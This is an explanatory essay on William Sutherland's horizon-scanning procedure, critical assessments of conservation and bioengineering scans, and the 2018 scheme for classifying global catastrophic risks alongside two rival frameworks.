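# William J. Sutherland on horizon scanning and classifying global catastrophic risks

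## William Sutherland and the steps of a horizon scan

William J. Sutherland (born 1956) is a conservation scientist at the University of Cambridge who has spent much of his career working on how a group of experts can notice new developments early and decide which deserve attention. He began as a field ecologist, with a 1980 doctoral thesis on oystercatchers and the cockles they eat. According to his profile at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), he started out as a birdwatcher and later combined field observations of behaviour with theoretical models to predict how changes in farming or climate would affect wildlife. He was a professor at the University of East Anglia until 2006 and later held the Miriam Rothschild Chair of Conservation Biology at Cambridge. His Cambridge staff page, *Prof William Sutherland CBE FRS*, now lists him as a research professor.

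Since 2009 Sutherland has led a yearly horizon scan of conservation. He has also promoted evidence-based conservation. He has written with CSER researchers on emerging issues in biological engineering and, in 2018, on how to classify global catastrophic risks.

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of threats and opportunities that are still little known. Participants in a scan put forward issues, each of which is a specific emerging development, narrower than a topic and broader than a single event. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, separate exploratory scanning, which looks for the first signals of something new, from issue-centred scanning, which looks for further signals of a known issue. Sutherland's yearly scans are exploratory. They also do not include advice, since choosing which issues to act on, and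 how, normally comes later and involves other tools, such as scenario planning.

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that could kill a significant portion of the human population. Few such events have happened, so researchers have to rely heavily on expert judgement. This probably helps explain why researchers at CSER, which has produced its own horizon scans since 2017, took up a method from conservation.

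### The hundred questions

Sutherland's first exercise of this kind, in 2005, aimed to list the 100 ecological questions that policy makers in the United Kingdom most wanted answered, and was not a horizon scan. Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues report in *Methods for collaboratively identifying research priorities and emerging issues* (2011) that 654 people helped to produce 1,003 candidate questions. A group of 13 people from government agencies, 15 from non-governmental organisations and 11 academics then met for two days to shorten the list. The academics had no vote, but were there to help with the wording and to point out questions that research had already answered.

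On the first day the policy makers marked questions on posters, putting gold stars (two points) on roughly the best tenth and silver stars (one point) on the next tenth. Questions without a star were dropped, and 188 remained after the discussion that followed. On the second day three groups working in parallel cut these to 100, choosing 33, 33 and 34. The organisers did not rank the final hundred because they thought ranking would push people towards broad questions.

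In Future Earth's *Any questions?*, a 2014 article on such exercises, Sutherland says that academics usually object that some proposals are not research questions, while policy makers object that some are not interesting or useful. The exercise works by finding questions that both groups accept. He had not been sure that anyone would publish the resulting paper, but it came out in 2006 and by 2011 had been downloaded more than any other paper in the British Ecological Society's journals.

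The voting was the weak point because people placed their stars in full view of one another. In later exercises, the organisers often held the first vote in the weeks before the meeting, with each participant scoring alone. Sutherland and his co-authors describe more rigorous voting as the major change they made as a result of experience.

### Why experts need a procedure

Sutherland and Mark Burgman, a risk analyst then at the University of Melbourne, gave eight recommendations for anyone who takes expert advice in "Use experts wisely", a 2015 *Nature* article. The University of Cambridge's press release for the article, *Experts Only*, reports the findings behind these recommendations. Personal values, mood and a stake in the outcome all sway experts, who often vastly overestimate their own objectivity and the reliability of their peers. Highly regarded experts routinely do no better than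 novices on judgement tasks.

Sutherland and his co-author advise consulting groups instead of individuals, and choosing diverse members who stay within their own areas. They also warn against being "starstruck" or bullied. Studies in fields from geopolitics to ecology have found that age, qualifications and years of experience do not explain how well an expert predicts events. Less self-assured people draw on a wider range of sources. Some experts are much better than others, but the only way to find out which is to test them.

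Wording the questions takes as much care as choosing the experts, because experts can interpret the same question differently. If asked "How many diseased animals are there in the area?", one expert will count animals that have recovered and another will not. Sutherland and Burgman recommend asking for upper and lower bounds and a degree of confidence, and making experts consider alternative theories. They also recommend that experts not advise on the decision itself, since doing so would assume that the expert and the decision-maker want the same things.

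The yearly scans follow most of this, except that the published procedure has no step for testing participants' past accuracy or giving the better judges more weight. This omission is understandable. In *Tips to get the best out of experts*, a chapter of his 2015 book *Trusting Judgements*, Burgman confines himself to well-defined facts, such as quantities, rates and the outcomes of events, where someone can eventually check the answers. Whether an issue is novel and important enough for a horizon scan is much less well defined, and its impact may take a decade to become clear.

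### Delphi and IDEA

Sutherland's procedure is derived from the Delphi method, in which experts score anonymously, see the group's information and score again. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour*, a guide for public-health modellers, describes a basic version in which each expert makes a judgement, receives a summary of all the judgements and judges again for one or more rounds. The analyst then combines the final answers mathematically, so the experts don't need to speak to each other.

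In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), participants look into a question and score it privately, discuss the evidence and their reasons for differing, then score it privately again. The organiser aggregates the second set of scores. Participants don't have to agree, whereas some Delphi studies run until the answers converge. A participant who moves towards the middle just to finish the process hides a disagreement that the reader would have wanted to know about.

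IDEA is mainly used for numerical estimation. For *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, for instance, specialists used it to estimate how intact groups of African species remain under nine kinds of land use. Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) use the name IDEA for a horizon scan in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, on which Sutherland is the last author. The yearly conservation scans have the same structure, though the method is described in their reports as a modified Delphi technique.

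Critics of Delphi say that it lends unjustified confidence to subjective judgements. Kemp and colleagues concede the subjectivity but reply that expert judgement is warranted where data are missing, and that structured methods have outperformed alternatives such as prediction markets. They also cite a review of a long-running Delphi exercise on the health sector, which had proved accurate on 14 of 18 issues. This is a fair defence of Delphi as a forecasting tool, but it applies only partly to horizon scans, whose participants do not make dated predictions. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) make the more modest complaint that most expert judgement in natural resource management still comes from informal, largely untested procedures, which they attribute to a shortage of worked examples.

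### Scope and collection

In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues report on the September 2025 workshop, the seventeenth in the yearly series. The table compares it with the 2010 workshop described in the methods paper.

| | 2010 workshop | 2025 workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Issues from each participant | 1 to 3 | 2 to 5 |
| Long list | 71 | 96 |
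| First-round scale | 1 to 10 | 1 to 1,000 |
| Second-round scale | 1 to 100 | 1 to 1,000 |
| Basis of the final list | mean rank, then consensus | median rank |
| Issues published | 15 | 15 |

The organiser starts by fixing the scope: the field, the region, how far ahead to look and whom to invite. Too wide a scope leaves people searching without direction. Staff on a US Forest Service project began with "natural resources and the environment", found in a pilot that this was hopelessly broad, and narrowed it to forests. In the 2026 scan, the criteria were novelty and potential impact on global biodiversity conservation within five to ten years. Cuts and shifts in funding worried conservationists in 2025, but six submissions about them did not meet these criteria because the changes were already happening and well known.

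About 25 people take part. The methods paper puts the comfortable limit for a full-group discussion at around 40, because in larger groups many participants grow frustrated at having too little chance to speak. A scan's results depend on who takes part, so the organisers try to invite people from different regions, disciplines and types of organisation. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland admit that this is hard, because language barriers get in the way and scholars are easily over-represented.

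Each participant then submits short summaries of two to five issues, found by reading and asking other people. Asking others lets a small group draw on the knowledge of many more people. The 26 participants in the 2026 scan consulted an estimated 700 people, although only a little over a tenth came from outside Europe, the USA and Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan. Software could search far more text, but it mostly relies on keywords, and choosing keywords requires some idea of what to look for. Two of the 2026 submissions turned out to have been produced by generative AI. The group gave them extra scrutiny, and neither reached the final fifteen.

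The most common fault at this stage is choosing issues that are too broad. A broad issue gets votes from everyone who cares about any of the narrower issues within it, and groups left to themselves tend to merge and widen issues. The result is usually already well known and too vague to guide a decision. For questions, Sutherland asks whether one research team could plausibly find the answer. For issues, Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017), in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, sent participants one example framed at different levels of detail. "Dual-use research", meaning research that can both help and harm, was level 1 and too broad, while a particular symposium on a moratorium was level 5 and too narrow. The level to aim for was 3, illustrated by the changing regulation of gain-of-function experiments, one type of dual-use research.

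### Scoring and the short list

Participants score the long list alone and in confidence, because otherwise they can follow a senior colleague's lead. Collating the scores takes tens of minutes, compared with about 30 seconds for a show of hands. The organisers of the 2026 scan merged duplicates and sent out 88 issues in three different random orders, so that tired scorers would not all neglect the same ones.

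In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, a score of 1,000 meant that an issue was poorly known and likely to have substantial environmental effects. A score of 1 meant that it was either well known, or poorly known but unlikely to matter much. The results are therefore not a ranking of dangers, since a well-known and severe threat belongs at the bottom with an obscure and trivial one.

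People also use a scale differently, some bunching their scores and others spreading them out, and the organiser has to correct for this before combining them. One way is the z-score, which restates a score as its distance from that scorer's own average, in units of that scorer's own spread:

z = (score − scorer's mean) ÷ scorer's standard deviation

Suppose two people score three issues.

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 |
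|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 900 | 800 | 700 |
| Scorer B | 100 | 500 | 300 |
| Raw average | 500 | 650 | 500 |
| A's z-score | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| B's z-score | −1.22 | 1.22 | 0 |
| Average z-score | 0 | 0.61 | −0.61 |

Issues 1 and 3 tie on raw averages because A prefers issue 1 by 200 points and B prefers issue 3 by 200 points. But 200 points is A's entire range and only half of B's. Relative to each scorer's standard deviation (81.6 for A, 163.3 for B), A's preference is twice as strong, so issue 1 ranks above issue 3. These figures use the population standard deviation. The sample standard deviation gives averages of 0, 0.5 and −0.5 for issues 1, 2 and 3, and the same order.

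Wintle, Boehm and colleagues used z-scores in their bioengineering scan. The conservation scans convert scores to ranks instead, which produces the same order again in this example. Ranks discard the distances between scores: someone who scores three issues 900, 200 and 190 has the same ranks as scorer A, although the last two are nearly level. But ranks are harder to exploit. With 88 issues, a participant who gives a favourite 1,000 and everything else 1 gives that favourite a z-score of about 9.3, whereas a top rank from one person out of 26 barely moves a median. The methods paper gives much the same reason for preferring mean ranks to mean scores, describing ranks as less sensitive to differences in how people vote.

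An average can also hide disagreement within a group. Kendall's W measures how closely several people's rankings agree, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For A and B it is 0.25, so the combined order reflects very little agreement.

The organiser next cuts the long list to a short list of about 35. Scores alone are not enough because, in the experience of Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, participants favour well-known topics even when the aim is to find unfamiliar ones. Participants therefore also record on the first-round form whether they had already heard of each issue. In the 2026 scan, three high-ranked issues became candidates for removal because more than 55% of participants had heard of them. Anyone could still argue for keeping a familiar or low-ranked issue, and the group kept one. This safeguard matters because the first scorers may have known nothing about an issue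 beyond its summary.

### Investigation, discussion and the second vote

Before the workshop, each participant receives four or five short-listed issues to investigate, never their own and usually outside their expertise. Without this step, the proposer might be the only person who had read anything about an issue. The reasoning for assigning issues to non-specialists is that they bring fewer preconceptions, and that any specialist in the room will speak up anyway. But 25 people cannot cover every field from fungal inoculants to optical chips, so on some issues the group may have nobody who can spot a technical mistake.

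At the workshop the group discusses the issues one at a time. In the 2010 version participants saw each issue's mean score, the share of the group who had heard of it and any written comments, but only the organiser knew who had proposed or investigated it. The proposer had to stay silent until two others had spoken. This rule keeps an enthusiast from framing the issue before anyone else has formed a view, while still letting the group hear what the enthusiast knows. The chair has to be firm in bringing the discussion back to whether an issue is new or an old one repackaged.

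Everyone then scores again in private. In 2010 the group still settled the final list by consensus, so a persuasive speaker could still sway the result. In 2025 the participants scored each issue right after discussing it, and at the end of the workshop the organisers revealed the fifteen with the best median ranks. A busy policy maker will read only about fifteen half-page summaries. Someone other than the proposer redrafts each summary, all the participants can edit the manuscript as co-authors, and the list appears in the journal *Trends in Ecology & Evolution*.

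## Judging the scans of biological engineering and conservation

The yearly conservation scans have run long enough for researchers to check the early lists against what happened. CSER researchers have also run the procedure twice on biological engineering, three years apart, and published enough of the scoring to allow some tests of the method.

### Two scans of biological engineering

Wintle and colleagues held their workshop in November 2016 and published the results in 2017. Kemp and colleagues held theirs in October 2019 and published in 2020. Both groups wanted issues that were novel, plausible and likely to have large effects on society, and each sorted its final twenty by how soon they would matter.

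| | 2017 scan | 2020 scan |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27, from the UK and US | 38, from six continents |
| Long list | 70 | 83 |
| Short list | 34 | 41 |
| Final list | 20 | 20 |
| Examples, under 5 years | human genome editing; military funding of bioengineering | crops for changing climates; philanthropists' influence on research |
| Examples, 5 to 10 years | illegal drugs from engineered yeast; tampering with digital DNA sequences | gene drives in agriculture; electronic probes that mimic neurons |
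| Examples, over 10 years | reusable vaccine and diagnostic platforms for new pandemics | pig organs for human transplants; malicious use of neurochemistry |

Only 25 of the 38 participants in the 2020 scan attended the workshop, and the absentees included everyone from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia. The second vote, which settled the list, therefore came from a less global group than the one that submitted the issues.

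Kemp and colleagues describe the two lists as substantially different, although several subjects recur in altered form, including gene drives (genetic changes that spread through a population faster than normal inheritance allows), vaccines made in plants and replacement organs. They give three reasons for the differences. First, they had widened the definition of bioengineering, but by their own count this explains only two of the twenty issues, the neuronal probes and the governance of cognitive enhancement. Second, half of the participants were new, with a higher proportion of social scientists. Third, research had advanced, and all the work behind the neuronal probes dated from the previous three years. Because the panel and the world changed together, nobody can say how much each contributed without having two panels scan the same field in the same year.

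Neither list ranks issues by importance. Wintle and colleagues say that theirs does not reflect what they think matters most, and they give three reasons why issues dropped out. Some were too well known in the field, such as the extreme risks posed by a small, malicious group with growing access to resources. Some were too broad, such as adaptive governance. Others seemed too improbable, too difficult or too distant, such as engineering nerve cells to connect better with computers.

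For anyone worried about global catastrophes, the first exclusion matters most. A small group using biotechnology to kill on a huge scale is among the gravest possibilities in the field, but the participants left it off the list because they had already heard of it. The third exclusion looked doubtful three years later, when the closely related neuronal probes appeared on the 2020 list with an expected horizon of five to ten years. Wintle and colleagues did recognise that distant issues can suit a horizon scan, and suggested a separate exercise for them.

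Some of the 2017 issues had advanced by 2020. In late 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls with edited genomes. A study published in 2019 reported plants with 17% more efficient photosynthesis and about 20% more biomass in the field. When COVID-19 arrived, developers built many of the first vaccine candidates on platforms meant for other diseases, such as influenza and Ebola. Wintle and colleagues had identified pandemic platforms as an issue but expected them to be most relevant after more than ten years. That was too late, though nobody could have known when a pandemic would come.

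A reviewer for the journal *eLife* asked whether the issues on the 2017 list had come into effect. Kemp and colleagues replied that a comprehensive answer would need its own method and article. They instead picked out issues that seemed to have become more prominent, so these successes are selected and most of the list remains unjudged.

### How far the scorers agreed

A published list of twenty issues looks like the judgement of a group, so it matters how far the members agreed. Wintle and colleagues measured agreement in the first-round scores, which participants gave before any discussion. They found a Kendall's W of 0.150 and called the agreement "substantial and statistically highly significant". It was statistically significant, but "substantial" is hard to defend.

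W is awkward to read by itself because the value to expect from pure chance depends on the number of scorers. If *m* people rank a list at random, W averages 1/*m*, which is 0.5 for two people and about 0.05 for twenty. The average correlation between pairs of scorers is easier to interpret, since it is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. W converts directly into it:

average correlation = (*m* × W − 1) ÷ (*m* − 1)

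Wintle and colleagues report on 210 pairs of scorers. Since 21 people form 210 pairs (21 × 20 ÷ 2), the analysis apparently covered 21 of the 27 participants. The average correlation is then (21 × 0.150 − 1) ÷ 20, or about 0.11, close to the reported median of 0.112. One participant's ranking of the issues would have been very little help in predicting another's.

The tiny p-value (below 10⁻¹⁵) doesn't contradict this. A p-value measures how confidently one can rule out zero agreement, and with 21 people scoring 70 issues, even weak agreement can produce a tiny one. Forty-eight of the 210 pairs of people correlated significantly, where chance alone would produce about ten. Wintle and colleagues add that those who agree "agree quite strongly", but the highest correlation between any two people was 0.463, so one person's ranking accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other's.

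A group's average can be useful even when its members agree only weakly, because averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each scorer. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way to estimate the reliability of an average, implies that a second panel of 21 people from the same pool would produce averages that correlate with the first panel's at about 0.7. That is high enough to tell the top of a long list from the bottom, but not to settle which issues fall just above or below a cut. A panel from a different pool might agree less with the first.

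The organisers' practice partly allows for this. In 2017 participants could rescue issues that were about to drop out, and they rescued two. Wintle and colleagues also declined to rank the final twenty because they found little difference between them. The case for stopping at twenty in 2020 is weaker. Kemp and colleagues cite a significant difference between the scores of the top and bottom twenty, and a much smaller spread within the top twenty. But sorting any list by score guarantees that the top half outscores the bottom half. A visible gap between the scores of the twentieth and twenty-first issues would have been a better reason to stop there.

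### The devil's advocates

Most forecasting methods are poor at identifying improbable events with very large effects. Kemp and colleagues tried to correct for this in 2020 by secretly appointing four participants as "devil's advocates". They asked two to submit more speculative and transformative issues, and the other two to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop.

The first pair submitted nine issues, of which six reached the short list and four the final twenty. Kemp and colleagues call this disproportionate success. With 38 participants and 20 places, each participant could expect about half an issue on the final list, and these two had four between them. However, they had also put forward more than four issues each, compared with roughly two each for everyone else on the long list, so it is fairer to compare success per issue.

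About half of the issues survived each stage (41 of 83, then 20 of 41), so tossing a coin for each issue is a reasonable model of each stage. Nine tosses give six or more heads about a quarter of the time, and six tosses give four or more heads about a third of the time. Over both stages, nine issues drawn at random from the 83 would include four or more of the final twenty about one time in seven. The advocates may have helped, but a result this likely by chance is weak evidence that they did.

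The advocates' issues were also almost as familiar as other people's. On average, 68% of participants had already heard of an advocate's issue, compared with 70% for issues overall. Kemp and colleagues point out that the advocates' figure falls to 61% without their two best-known issues, but removing the best-known issues would lower anyone's average.

The 70% is high for an exercise meant to find novel issues. In the 2026 conservation scan, an issue became a candidate for removal once more than 55% of participants had heard of it, and the average bioengineering issue would have exceeded that threshold. This is partly excusable because the bioengineering panels consisted largely of people who work in or around the field, and an issue familiar to them could still be news to a minister or a health official. The 2017 scan was explicitly meant to find issues that were little known outside biological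 engineering. Even so, these lists are better understood as specialists telling outsiders what is coming than as specialists discovering issues they had missed.

### The first conservation scan, ten years on

In *Ten years on* (2019), the fullest check on any of these scans, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues revisited the fifteen topics that the first conservation scan identified in 2009. They wrote a short review of each topic, counted the scientific and news articles that mentioned it in the years before and after the scan, and scored its change in importance with a Delphi-style procedure.

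| Development since 2009 | Topics |
|---|---|
| Widespread salience and effects | 5 |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Not emerged | 3 |

The five most successful topics included microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones to collect environmental data. Eleven of the fifteen topics had at least a moderate effect, which is a good result given that they were chosen partly because few people knew about them. Sutherland and Ockendon give a somewhat more favourable informal account in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, where "almost all" of the issues have grown in importance.

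A survey of conservation organisations helps to show how obscure the topics had been. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland report that in 2010, among 12 global organisations, 77% had not heard of microplastics, 54% had not heard of synthetic meat and 31% had not heard of mobile sensing. These percentages cannot come from 12 respondents, since the closest possible figure to 77% would be 75%, but ten out of 13 is 77%. *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review*, by Sutherland, Allison and colleagues, contains the original survey. All fifteen of its "heard of" figures fit 13 people, while the figures for what the organisations were doing fit 12. One organisation probably had two respondents, since the paper has 13 authors besides Sutherland and two of them come from the same body.

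The slip changes little, but the "77%" represents ten people. Eight of the 12 organisations were British bodies such as Natural England and the Woodland Trust, so the group was not very global. Two large global organisations had declined to rate the issues because their interests were too wide. The survey does show that microplastics were unfamiliar to most of a small group of senior British conservationists whose job was to know about such issues.

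The organisers repeated the survey in 2018. Awareness had risen for all fifteen topics, most of all for microplastics and synthetic meat. Sutherland and colleagues found that the share of organisations working on a topic had risen for nine topics and fallen for six.

There is reason to discount the review somewhat, because some of the reviewers, including Sutherland, had run the original scan and were scoring the importance of topics they had themselves called important. Article counts are a useful check because they do not depend on the reviewers' opinions, but they measure attention, and a topic can get heavy news coverage without affecting wildlife much.

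A more serious gap is that the review covers only issues the scan picked. Sutherland began scanning because conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental costs of biofuels before President George W. Bush announced a biofuels programme in 2006 and the European Union followed with similar measures. To learn whether scans prevent such surprises, someone would have to list the developments that mattered most to conservation between 2009 and 2019 and count how many the scanners had flagged. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland accept that this work remains to be done.

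Another useful test would compare the chosen issues with those that participants voted down. If the rejected issues had grown in importance as often as the chosen ones, the scoring and discussion would have added nothing to the first collection of ideas. The data for this test exist for biological engineering, because Kemp and colleagues put the anonymised scores for the 2020 long list, short list and final list online.

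Participants in the scans do not seem simply to promote their own fields. In their review of ten years of scans, Sutherland and colleagues found little evidence that the topics chosen followed the participants' expertise. The final list of the 2017 bioengineering scan leaned towards health and medicine, although more of the group worked on food, agriculture and the environment. Participants can still overlook what none of them knows about, and Sutherland and Ockendon say that they have struggled to find people with a good grasp of a wide range of new technologies.

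### Opinion and prediction

The best-known attack on Delphi is Harold Sackman's 1975 book *Delphi Critique*. Sackman argued that people who use the method mistake opinion for systematic prediction, and that the false precision of its numbers makes people overconfident in the result.

Wintle and colleagues concede part of this, writing that trend analysis will probably do better when someone wants to forecast a precisely defined event and has past data. They see their own task as adding some structure to a group's judgement about complex futures for which no tidy data exist. They also cite a review which found that Delphi improves on traditional meetings, and say they believe the benefits carry over to broader work on the future. It is reasonable to believe this, though a horizon scan makes no dated predictions against which to check it.

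Kemp and colleagues cite a health-sector Delphi that was accurate on 14 of 18 issues. This is thin evidence even for Delphi as a forecasting tool, because a method with a true accuracy anywhere between about 55% and 90% could easily produce that score. The score is also less impressive if the questions were easy, since a forecaster who predicts only that existing trends will continue can often do well.

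The scanners have a better answer on false precision, since their final bioengineering lists are unranked and use only broad time bands. Sackman's worry about undue confidence is harder to dismiss. Kemp and colleagues support the value of scanning by noting that the conservation scans identified microplastics, gene editing for invasive species and cultivated meat about six years before the public noticed them. But the yearly scans had published more than 150 issues by 2020, and three famous successes are little evidence of how the rest turned out. A reader who sees the same few examples in paper after paper will probably overestimate the hit rate.

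### Accuracy and preparedness

The yearly scan has since come to include a regular review of past issues. In the 2025 scan, Sutherland and colleagues report that, according to a ten-year retrospective, many of the issues raised in the scans later grow in importance. The following year's scan reviewed the issues for 2016. According to Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025), artificial intelligence had spread through conservation faster than expected, while international agreements had partly averted unregulated fishing in the central Arctic.

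The Arctic case shows why a simple hit rate can mislead. If a warning leads governments to act and the harm never comes, a reviewer who counts only the issues that came about will mark the warning as a failure. Mongabay therefore describes the purpose of scanning as better preparedness rather than accuracy.

This is a sensible aim, but it makes a scan hard to fault, because even when an issue fades, the warning may have worked. To credit the scan, one needs evidence that somebody acted because of it. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland say that nobody has yet tested this, and that influence is hard to trace because policy decisions draw on many sources without attribution. The clearest known use is by the UK's Natural Environment Research Council, which has drawn on the scans in its strategic planning and also helps to pay for them. Still, the scans don't have to achieve much to be worthwhile,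 since Sutherland and Ockendon put the yearly budget at £9,000, though this presumably leaves out the participating experts' time.

The 2010 survey offers some evidence on preparedness, and it is not very encouraging. Sutherland and colleagues asked each organisation to rate how much each issue would affect its work and how urgently it planned to respond, then to reconsider after seeing the other organisations' ratings. Seeing those ratings substantially raised the expectation of action on eight of the 15 issues. But the organisations' plans favoured issues they already knew about. Eleven of the 12 organisations saw a need for research, policy or action on assisted colonisation (moving species to new areas as the climate changes), which 92% of respondents had heard of. Three saw such a need for microplastics, no more than were already working on the issue, and none did for synthetic meat.

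Waiting may have been reasonable, given how little anyone knew about microplastics in 2010. The organisations also named the events that would change their minds, and Fauna & Flora International's trigger for microplastics was evidence of harm to whole populations. A named trigger gives an organisation something definite to watch for, but it helps only if someone keeps watching. Sutherland and colleagues were unsure that busy organisations would find the money and staff to follow up even their top priorities.

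## Classifying global catastrophic risks and gathering the evidence

A horizon scan ends with a list of separate issues, which doesn't show whether two of them could lead to the same disaster or whether one precaution would help against both. In 2018 Sutherland and five CSER researchers published a short paper on this problem, *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, with Shahar Avin as lead author. It breaks each catastrophe into the steps by which it would kill people. According to the note that opens the 2024 reprint, the paper has provided a framework for much of CSER's research.

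### The three dimensions

An analyst classifies a scenario by working out which critical systems it would damage, how the damage would spread around the world, and which human failings would let it happen. A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Spread is a separate dimension because damage to a critical system doesn't always threaten most of humanity, as with a regional crop failure.

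| Dimension | Groups | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical systems | physical, biogeochemical, cellular, anatomical, whole organism, ecological, sociotechnological | the carbon cycle; food supply; health services |
| Global spread mechanisms | natural global-scale processes, human-made networks, replicators | wind and ocean currents; air travel; viruses |
| Prevention and mitigation failures | individual, interpersonal, institutional, beyond institutional | short-term thinking; a regulator too close to its industry; conflict between states |

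The critical systems form a hierarchy. People die directly when lower-level systems such as anatomy fail, while higher-level systems such as food and health services keep the population at its present size. One mechanism of spread is the replicator, which is anything that copies itself, including a computer worm or an ideology. Mechanisms can also combine, as when a virus travels by plane.

For a large asteroid, the critical system is the global food supply, which fails because dust from the impact blocks sunlight for longer than people can cope with. The spread mechanism is the atmosphere, which carries the dust to regions far from the impact. The prevention failure is that nobody had the technology to deflect the asteroid.

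Avin and colleagues stop there, but the prevention failure would have causes of its own. A space agency might have neglected the problem (institutional), or several governments might each have waited for another to pay (beyond institutional). Their fullest example of an institutional failure is the Fukushima nuclear accident. The authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry also had to promote it, which gave them a conflict of interest long before the tsunami.

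### Three uses

Avin and colleagues placed eight scenarios on a grid of critical systems against spread mechanisms: asteroid impact, volcanic super-eruption, natural pandemic, ecosystem collapse, nuclear war, an engineered pathogen, weaponised AI, and the sudden end of a geoengineering programme. Asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear war are very different hazards, but all three could block sunlight and lead to mass starvation.

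This overlap matters for the scheme's first use, comparing precautions across risks. Deflection helps only against asteroids and disarmament only against nuclear war, but food production that doesn't depend on sunlight, such as growing mushrooms on dead wood, would help in all three cases. Someone who studied each threat separately would undervalue such food production.

A measure that helps against several risks is not necessarily the best investment, and Avin and colleagues say that probability, effectiveness and cost also matter. The grid contains none of these, and the probabilities of some risks are seriously disputed. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review by Sundaram and Mani (2025) for the United Nations and the International Science Council, cites one estimate of 1 in 6 for a civilisation-threatening eruption this century and another of 1 in 10,000. The estimates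 partly concern different events, since the lower one, from the philosopher Toby Ord, is for a catastrophe that would permanently destroy humanity's prospects. The grid cannot help a planner decide how much of the value of emergency food comes from its use after an eruption.

The second use is to list the expertise a problem needs. For an asteroid, an organiser would invite astronomers, atmospheric scientists, crop scientists and, easiest to forget, people who study why governments neglect rare dangers. The list is only a rough guide because, as the paper acknowledges, critical systems do not match academic disciplines one to one.

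The third use is to look for neglected combinations. Seven groups of systems, three of spread mechanisms and four of failures give 84 combinations, or 13,335 if a scenario can involve more than one group of each type. Most will be of no interest, and the paper has no procedure for choosing which to study. The kind of scoring used in horizon scans might help with this. Avin and colleagues recommend horizon scanning, but for monitoring known scenarios and keeping the classification up to date.

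An empty cell is also hard to interpret. The eight scenarios were chosen partly because they were familiar and plausible, so a cell may be empty because the combination is harmless or because nobody has thought about it.

### Overlaps and the missing dimension

The critical systems overlap, as Avin and colleagues acknowledge. Ocean acidity, for example, is linked to the carbon, sulphur and water cycles. This makes counting cells misleading, since a scenario that disturbs four linked systems can look worse than one that destroys a single vital system.

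A bigger limitation is that the grid covers only two of the three dimensions. Avin and colleagues describe the third, prevention and mitigation failures, but leave it out of the grid because including it would mean splitting each scenario into many narrower ones. For a laboratory accident alone, an analyst would have to consider a worker's poor skill or perception of risk, bad incentives and understaffing at the institution, and weak monitoring and enforcement at higher levels. As a result, a pandemic that starts with a laboratory accident occupies the same cells as one that starts because a government underfunded veterinary surveillance, even though the two call for different policies.

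The missing dimension is arguably the one policy makers need most, because they can change a laboratory's staffing but not how a virus replicates. Avin and colleagues expected others to add it in a later, collaborative version.

### Two rival classifications

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), classify extinction risks by how they get past three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. They class an asteroid as natural in origin, "large" in scale because the first damage is already worldwide, and a "habitat" risk in its final stage because survivors cannot grow food. The probability of extinction is then:

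p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e the chance that the global catastrophe leads to extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that c is 1 in 10,000, g is 1 and e is 1 in 10, so that p is 1 in 100,000. Halving either c, through deflection, or e, through secure food supplies, would reduce p to 1 in 200,000. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that g is close to 1 for a large asteroid and very hard to reduce, so they would spend on prevention and resilience.

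This gives a planner a way to divide a budget, which the 2018 scheme lacks. But the categories are much coarser than the 45 critical systems that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count in the earlier paper. They also class nuclear winter as a habitat risk, so it is still linked with asteroids. However, the same class includes environmental changes that push human fertility below replacement, and emergency food would be useless against those.

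Their focus on extinction also affects how they value a precaution. If emergency food kept most people alive after an impact, it would avert much of the global catastrophe and so reduce g. Someone who wants to prevent billions of deaths therefore has more reason to pay for such food than the asteroid example suggests.

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, first published in 2018, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) object to the field's focus on hazards, the external sources of danger. They define existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. Vulnerability means the weaknesses in human systems that make people more likely to succumb, and exposure means the extent and nature of the contact between hazard and vulnerability. Vulnerability and exposure can each be ontological (a result of human nature or of our place in space and time), passive (from failing to act), active (from acting badly)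 or intentional.

In an asteroid strike, the asteroid would be the hazard, humanity's confinement to one planet would be an ontological exposure, and food reserves left inadequate by inaction would be a passive vulnerability. On this view, deflecting the asteroid solves only part of the problem, because the food supply would be just as fragile in a volcanic eruption. Liu and colleagues also worry that governments will use a simple technical fix as an excuse to avoid harder reforms.

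Looking at vulnerability can also reveal dangers that a list of hazards misses. The only volcanic scenario in the 2018 grid is a super-eruption. Sundaram and Mani describe later work, led by Mani, on places where volcanoes lie so close to shipping lanes, submarine cables and other critical systems that a smaller eruption could start a global cascade of failures. But almost any social problem can count as a vulnerability, and the multiplication can't actually be carried out until someone specifies how to measure each term.

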